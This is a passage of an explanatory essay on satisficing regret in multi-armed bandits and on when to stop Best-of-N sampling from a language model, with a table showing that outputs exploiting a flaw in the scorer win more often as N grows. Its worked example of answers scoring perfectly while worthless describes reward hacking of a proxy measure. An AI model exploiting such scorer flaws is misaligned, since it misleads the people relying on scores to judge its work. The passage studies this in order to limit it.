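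An agent can also fix a threshold and count only its shortfalls below that, which is called satisficing regret. With a threshold of 0.9, it rejects on average nine arms, each falling short by an average of 0.45, before it finds a good enough one, for a total of about 4. After that its satisficing regret stops growing, though its regret measured against the ceiling of 1 keeps growing by an average of 0.05 per pull. Real payoffs are usually noisy, so an agent may keep a poor arm or give up a good one by mistake. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) addresses whether satisficing regret can still stay constant under noise, and whether unusually large losses can be kept rare.

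The thresholds work equally well when the set of arms is finite but enormous. An agent that wants an arm from the top eighth needs about eight tries, whether there are a thousand arms, a million or infinitely many. To find the best arm in a finite set, it would need to try about half of them on average, even if it could recognise the best on sight. An agent choosing from a million arms can fairly be criticised for missing the best one, and its defence is that the search would have taken too long. That defence weakens as computers get faster. With infinitely many arms, a faster computer can still find a better arm, but there is no best arm for the agent to miss.

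### When should a language model stop sampling?

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If answers have a maximum length, the set of possible answers is finite but far too large to search completely. A model that chooses among 100,000 word pieces at each step and writes at most 1,000 of them can produce about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. If length were unlimited and longer answers always scored higher, no answer would be best.

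The algorithm that learns when to stop Best-of-N sampling treats an answer's score as its true value. But a score is usually only a proxy for quality, and an answer may score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

Suppose that 999 answers in 1,000 get a score equal to their true quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The other one exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it gets a perfect score but is worthless.

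| Answers sampled | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.37 |

The score keeps rising as the system has more answers to choose from, but quality is highest at 31 answers and then falls, so nobody looking only at the scores would notice anything wrong. With a few answers, the system mostly picks out good work. With a thousand, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one worthless answer with a perfect score, and it keeps such an answer whenever it finds one.

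Best-of-N sampling resembles quantilizing with q = 1/N, because keeping the best of N answers makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. If each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being worthless, the chance of ending up with a worthless one from 31 is therefore at most 3.1 per cent. The bound also suggests why stopping early can be right even when extra answers take no effort. Stopping limits how much the search can favour answers that score well only because of mistakes in the agent's measure of success.

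The right place to stop depends on how common the flaw is. Quality is highest at 22 answers if the flaw affects one answer in 500, and at about 100 if it affects one in 10,000. The scores can't show this rate, so someone has to check answers in another way. They would have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one example of a flaw that affects one in 1,000.
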